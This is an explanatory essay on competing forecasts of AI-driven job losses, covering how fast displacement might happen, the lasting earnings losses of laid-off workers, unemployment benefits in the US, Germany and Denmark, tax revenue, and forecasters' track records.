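In the best-known pessimistic forecast, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in May 2025 that within five years AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent. Fortune (2026) reports that he was more hopeful in May 2026, when he argued that people whose jobs are 90 percent automated will expand into the remaining 10 percent. In June, he published a policy essay alongside proposals for dealing with job displacement. In the essay he argued that large and lasting job losses may be inherent in a technology that copies so much of human thinking, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (2026). Puri's *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (2026) reports that he warned in November about "some" entry-level white-collar jobs, which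 is much weaker than half, though the wording may be the reporter's.

Amodei's company sells AI to employers, so it benefits if they believe AI can do their employees' work. But 凤凰网 also relays a report that AI executives have softened their warnings because their companies are preparing to go public. Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote in July 2026 that he saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, presents this as a correction of Amodei, but that is premature because the five years in Amodei's forecast run until 2030.

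Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, expected far less. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated that about a fifth of paid work in the US was exposed to AI, and that companies would find it profitable to automate less than a quarter of that within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all paid work. If AI cuts the cost of that work by about 14 percent, productivity rises by roughly 0.66 percent over the decade (0.046 × 0.144). The 4.6 percent figure is the weak point because it relied on studies of GPT-4 and of computer vision systems, both far behind today's AI.

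In July 2026 Acemoglu joined more than 200 economists, executives and researchers in signing an open letter about AI's economic effects. They urged governments to prepare for a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution", according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026). Acemoglu evidently takes bigger effects seriously, though his signature doesn't mean he now expects mass unemployment.

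*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) covers the fast end of the range. Anton Korinek leads Anthropic's research on the economics of transformative AI. The paper models three scenarios to 2030 without assigning them probabilities. In the modest scenario, unemployment rises by 0.1 percentage points. In the substantial one, output is 8 percent higher than it would be without AI, while employment in "cognitive" occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) falls by about 4 percent. In the extreme one, the economy grows by 15 percent a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) puts overall unemployment in that scenario at nearly 12 percent.

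The model leaves out financial crises, and layoffs in it don't reduce consumer demand, so it could understate the damage in the extreme scenario. But that scenario also requires very fast growth, which Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* describes as beyond anything in economic history.

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy professionals, 38 "superforecasters" with exceptional records of accurate prediction, and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. On average, the economists gave a 14 percent chance to "rapid" progress, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. They gave 47 percent to moderate progress and 39 percent to slow progress.

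The economists' median forecast was that 61.0 percent of American adults would be working or looking for work in 2030, down from 62.6 percent in early 2025. They expected 61.5 percent if AI progress were slow, so they attributed about half a point of the decline to faster progress. If progress were rapid, they expected 59.3 percent in 2030 and 55 percent in 2050, with about 10 million jobs lost to AI by then. They expected modest effects mainly because electricity, cars and personal computers each took decades to change the economy.

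There is a lot of uncertainty around those medians. Karger and colleagues' pooled forecasts from the economists gave about a one-in-seven chance that fewer than 45 percent of adults would be in the labour force in 2050 under rapid progress. The sample is also small, and only two of its members came from the group of Nobel laureates and other well-known economists.

The IMF's Gopinath said in 2024 that 30 percent of jobs in advanced economies were at high risk of AI substitution, compared with 20 percent in emerging markets (Ma, 2024, *IMF official delivers stark warning on AI’s potential*). These figures measure exposure and are not forecasts of job losses. They give no date by which the jobs would disappear.

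| Forecast | AI capability | Adoption | New work for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2025 | Can do much entry-level office work | Within five years | Too little to prevent high unemployment |
| Acemoglu, 2024 | Can help with about a fifth of work | Under a quarter of that within ten years | None counted in the main estimate |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | Better than people at most cognitive work | Very fast by 2030 | Almost none in offices, plenty elsewhere |
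| Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues | Probably moderate progress by 2030 | Slow, as with electricity | Growth in care and services |
| IMF, 2024 | A threat to 30 percent of jobs in rich countries | No date | Not estimated |

### Why speed matters so much

If AI displaced 10 percent of America's roughly 160 million jobs, the losses would average about 67,000 jobs a month if spread over 20 years, or about 667,000 a month over two years.

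American employers lay off or dismiss about 1.7 million people in an ordinary month. If all the displacement came through layoffs, the slow version would add 4 percent to that number, which is too little to notice. The fast version would add nearly 40 percent, bringing the total to about 2.4 million a month. That is close to the worst months of the 2008–09 recession, but it would last for two years.

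Unemployment can still hold steady with 1.7 million layoffs a month, because employers also hire more than 5 million people in a typical month and most people who lose a job find another. The level of unemployment also depends on how long people take to find work, as in the earlier example of slow and fast displacement. The table shows the extra unemployment once it has levelled off, for a labour force of about 172 million.

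| | New job within 6 months | New job within 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 67,000 displaced a month | 0.2 percentage points | 0.7 percentage points |
| 667,000 displaced a month | 2.3 percentage points | 7.0 percentage points |

The bottom right-hand cell is the most realistic for fast displacement, because when many workers lose their jobs at once, they also take longer to find new ones. If ten former claims clerks apply for each vacancy instead of two, most of them will search for longer.

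If AI displaces workers slowly, employers may not need to lay anyone off. About 3 million Americans quit their jobs each month, and an employer can shrink a department by not replacing workers who quit, as the telephone companies did with their operators. The harm then falls on people who would otherwise have been hired, which is roughly the pattern in the payroll data on young workers.

The number of unemployed Americans was still falling in November 2026. For Amodei's lower figure of 10 percent unemployment to come true by May 2030, that number would have to rise by about 10 million, or roughly 250,000 a month from December 2026, after subtracting everyone who finds work.

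In the economists' rapid scenario, more than half of the job losses they attribute to AI by 2050 would happen in the first few years. Labour force participation in 2030 would already be 2.2 percentage points lower under rapid progress than under slow progress, a difference of about 6 million people. Karger and colleagues compare the size of this drop with the fall in participation at the start of the pandemic, though most of these people would not return to the labour force.

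In Korinek's extreme scenario, cognitive workers fall from 62.2 to 48.7 percent of the labour force, according to Yicai. That is a loss of about 23 million positions. Korinek and colleagues find that their three scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, so most of those positions would have to disappear in about two years, at nearly a million a month. A calm job market in 2026 therefore would not rule this out.

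Korinek emphasises adoption. He told Michigan Public that "if the AI can do amazing things but nobody uses it," it won't have an economic impact (*A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy*, 2026).

### How long a layoff hurts

Laid-off workers can keep losing income even after they find another job. In a 1993 study, the economists Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan followed Pennsylvania workers who had spent at least six years with an employer before losing their jobs in the mass layoffs of the 1980s. Six years after the layoffs, their annual earnings losses still equalled about a quarter of their old pay. They had lost their seniority and the use of skills that were valuable mainly to their old employer, and many had moved to firms that paid less.

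Workers lose more income when they are laid off in a recession. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter estimated in 2011 how much American men with at least three years' service lose over the twenty years after a mass layoff. The men lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their former pay if unemployment was below 6 percent when they were laid off, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 percent. If AI layoffs come in a downturn, as Gopinath expects, the damage per worker could be about twice as large as when unemployment is low.

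Workers' losses after a layoff also differ between countries. A 2023 study by Antoine Bertheau and colleagues compared workers who lost jobs in seven European countries. The losses were smallest in Denmark and Sweden and about three times as large in Italy, Spain and Portugal, with France and Austria in between.

The damage a recession does to new graduates' earnings tends to fade. Philip Oreopoulos and two colleagues found that Canadians who left college in a recession initially earned about 9 percent less than those who graduated in better times, but caught up within about ten years. Most of them could eventually move to better employers in the same line of work. Graduates who trained as programmers may not have that option if companies permanently need fewer junior programmers.

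All of this evidence comes from periods when most displaced workers' skills were still worth something to another employer. Korinek's model is more optimistic than the evidence on this point. In the model, an office worker who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage, but in reality they would start as a trainee.

### Whether AI would take the replacement jobs too

Amodei's hopeful argument of May 2026 relies on the Jevons paradox. The economist William Stanley Jevons noticed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient, because cheaper power had so many uses. If AI does nine-tenths of the work of reviewing a contract, one lawyer can review ten times as many contracts. But a law firm will keep all its lawyers on that work only if clients want ten times as many reviews. Demand could conceivably grow that much for software, which companies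 never seem to have enough of, but this is much less likely for payroll or tax returns.

The argument fails altogether if AI can also do the last tenth. In its June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) warned that AI may become "a general substitute for human labor". In that case, a displaced bookkeeper who retrained as a benefits adviser might find that AI could already do that job too.

Economic theory supports both outcomes, depending on whether some necessary work still requires people. Korinek and colleagues explain that in standard models all the gains from automation eventually go to workers, because companies keep building machines until capital earns no more than it used to, while labour stays scarce. But labour is no longer scarce if machines can do everything. In Korinek's 2024 model of an economy after AGI, output grows by more than 18 percent a year while wages collapse, unless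 governments redistribute income.

In the extreme scenario for 2030, physical work remains scarce, so wages outside the cognitive occupations are 34 percent higher than they would be without AI, while cognitive wages are 11.5 percent lower. Once lost jobs are included, office workers as a group would earn roughly 30 percent less, while many builders and nurses would be earning more than ever before. This would be quite unlike an ordinary recession, and it's hard to guess how such a country would vote. The scenario assumes that robotics doesn't advance rapidly. If it did, it would threaten the jobs that displaced office workers are supposed to take.

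Under the survey's rapid scenario, which includes capable robots, the economists still expected care and service work to grow to 57 percent of the labour force by 2050. They expected industrial jobs to shrink to 8 percent and office and analytical work to hold its share at about 20 percent, which is almost the opposite of a white-collar collapse. The superforecasters were more pessimistic about office and analytical work, forecasting a share of 16 percent.

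In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) found the same crux when they used language models to break down arguments about AI from a long-running interview podcast. Sam Altman of OpenAI and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs. They differ over whether displacement will correct itself without government action, which evidence could settle, and whether a few people will collect most of the gains. They also differ over values, including how much instability is worth accepting for a better average outcome, which evidence can't settle.

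This question also affects which policies make sense. Nearly 72 percent of the economists supported retraining for AI, while 37 percent supported a universal basic income and 14 percent a job guarantee. Retraining is sensible if there will be jobs to train for, as most of the economists expect. The public favoured all three policies.

### Unemployment benefits and wage support

How badly a displaced worker's household suffers depends a great deal on where it lives.

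| | United States | Germany | Denmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual benefit | Around half of previous pay, up to a state limit | 60 percent of take-home pay, or 67 percent for parents | Up to 90 percent of previous pay, with a low ceiling |
| Usual maximum duration | 26 weeks, less in some states | 12 months, longer for older workers | Two years |
| Graduates who have never worked | No insurance benefit | No insurance benefit, but means-tested support | A reduced benefit if they join an insurance fund |

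In ordinary years, fewer than a third of unemployed Americans receive unemployment insurance. It generally excludes freelancers, people who resigned and people looking for their first job, and payments stop before a long job search is over. So far, AI seems to be hurting mostly young people whom employers never hired, and not being hired doesn't qualify them for benefits.

The limits on unemployment insurance also make it a poor buffer against layoffs of well-paid staff. A product manager on $180,000, like the one in Citrini's memo, would receive at most $450 a week in California under the 2025 rules, about 13 percent of her old pay. Her income would also fall steeply in Denmark, where benefits are capped at about 21,000 kroner a month (a little over $3,000), but the fall would be smaller and the payments would last four times as long. However, Danish insurance is voluntary, and people who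 never joined a fund must rely on less generous help.

Governments showed in 2020 and 2021 that they can do much more in an emergency. The United States added $600 a week to unemployment benefits for four months and opened a temporary programme for freelancers. Peter Ganong, Pascal Noel and Joseph Vavra calculated that about three-quarters of eligible workers could receive more than they had earned. Germany expanded *Kurzarbeit*, or short-time work, in which employers cut hours and the state replaces much of the lost pay. About 6 million Germans were on it in April 2020. American unemployment rose from 3.5 to nearly 15 percent that spring, while German unemployment rose by just over one percentage point.

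But those programmes covered a temporary loss of business. A closed restaurant would need its waiters again, whereas an insurer whose software handles claims may never need its clerks again. Paying the insurer to keep them would mostly postpone the layoffs. That could still be worth doing if it spread two years of layoffs over five, because fewer people would be competing for vacancies at once. One proposal in Amodei's essay, tax breaks for companies that keep their staff, would work similarly. Such schemes waste a lot of money on jobs that were safe anyway. Research led by David Autor found that only a quarter to a third of the money in America's main wage support programme of 2020 went to workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs.

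凤凰网 reports that Amodei also wants wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who take a lower-paid job. The United States has tried this on a small scale for older workers who lost their jobs because of trade. Karger and colleagues cite a study of the programme by Hyman, Kovak and Leive, who found that it shortened unemployment by more than a quarter of a year on average and raised total earnings by over $18,000. It also paid for itself through higher taxes and lower spending on benefits. This is encouraging evidence that wage insurance can help with lasting losses, although jobs were still available to these workers.

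### When the tax base depends on wages

Governments would have to pay for all this partly with taxes on the people losing their jobs. Personal income taxes and social security contributions bring in about two-thirds of tax revenue in the United States and Germany, and more than half in Denmark. Most of the income tax comes from pay rather than from dividends and other returns on capital. A German company that replaces an employee with software stops paying contributions towards pensions, health care and unemployment insurance just as the employee starts to draw on them.

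How severe the harm would be depends on whether AI makes the country richer. In Korinek's extreme scenario, American output reaches $44.4 trillion in 2030, compared with $33.6 trillion without AI, while labour's share drops from 60 to 45 percent. Workers' total income is about $20 trillion in both cases, so taxes on wages could raise about as much with AI as without it. Capital owners' income is nearly $11 trillion higher, and a 20 percent tax on that increase would raise more than $2 trillion a year. That is more than the $720 billion it would cost to give 12 million extra unemployed people $60,000 each.

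The obstacle in this scenario would be political, because governments would have to tax owners of capital who had just become much richer and could move some of their profits abroad. Anthropic accepts in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that lasting displacement would require new sources of tax revenue and new ways to share it, but says it is less certain about the right answers.

Two other situations would be worse for public finances. If layoffs cause a slump, as in the pessimistic version of Fornaro and Wolf's model, wages fall and there is no boom in output to replace the lost tax revenue. And if the profits from automating German offices go to American technology companies, Germany has to support the displaced workers but cannot tax much of the new income. So although the United States has a weaker safety net than Germany, it probably has a better chance of being able to afford a stronger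 one.

### The forecasters' record

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (October 2026) scored 18 months of predictions about AI. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. Todd, who writes about advanced AI and had expected faster progress than most, predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. They reached 94 percent by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

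Even some aggressive forecasts have held up fairly well. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that many readers found far-fetched, describes AI quickly becoming superhuman. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, estimated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. They raised the estimate to about 75 percent in July. They were grading their own work, and the range of 70 to 90 percent that Todd quotes also comes from their blog.

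This record is a good reason to give rapid progress more than the 14 percent chance that economists gave it, mostly before the breakthroughs of 2026. But even if they had been certain of rapid progress, they would have forecast labour force participation of 59.3 percent in 2030 instead of 61.0. That is about 4.6 million fewer people in the labour force, a serious loss but well short of Amodei's forecast. For his forecast to come true, the economists would also have to be wrong about what happens after AI becomes capable. Karger and colleagues find that experts' long-run economic forecasts differ more because of disagreement about this than about the pace of AI progress.

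Forecasters have made smaller errors about adoption than about capability. Most of the forecasters Todd discusses expected AI to assist with 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7 percent. Their forecast was too low by less than a third, whereas Todd's FrontierMath forecast was too low by about two-thirds. Superforecasters also underestimated revenue. They predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. So businesses are buying AI quickly, even if they haven't yet used it to replace many people.

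Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on jobs and economic growth by now. They deserve only a little credit, because nearly everyone, including Todd, made the same prediction. Amodei's warning cannot be judged until 2030, and Korinek's extreme scenario differs little from the modest one before 2028. The employment figures for 2028 and 2029 will be the first to distinguish the two scenarios clearly.
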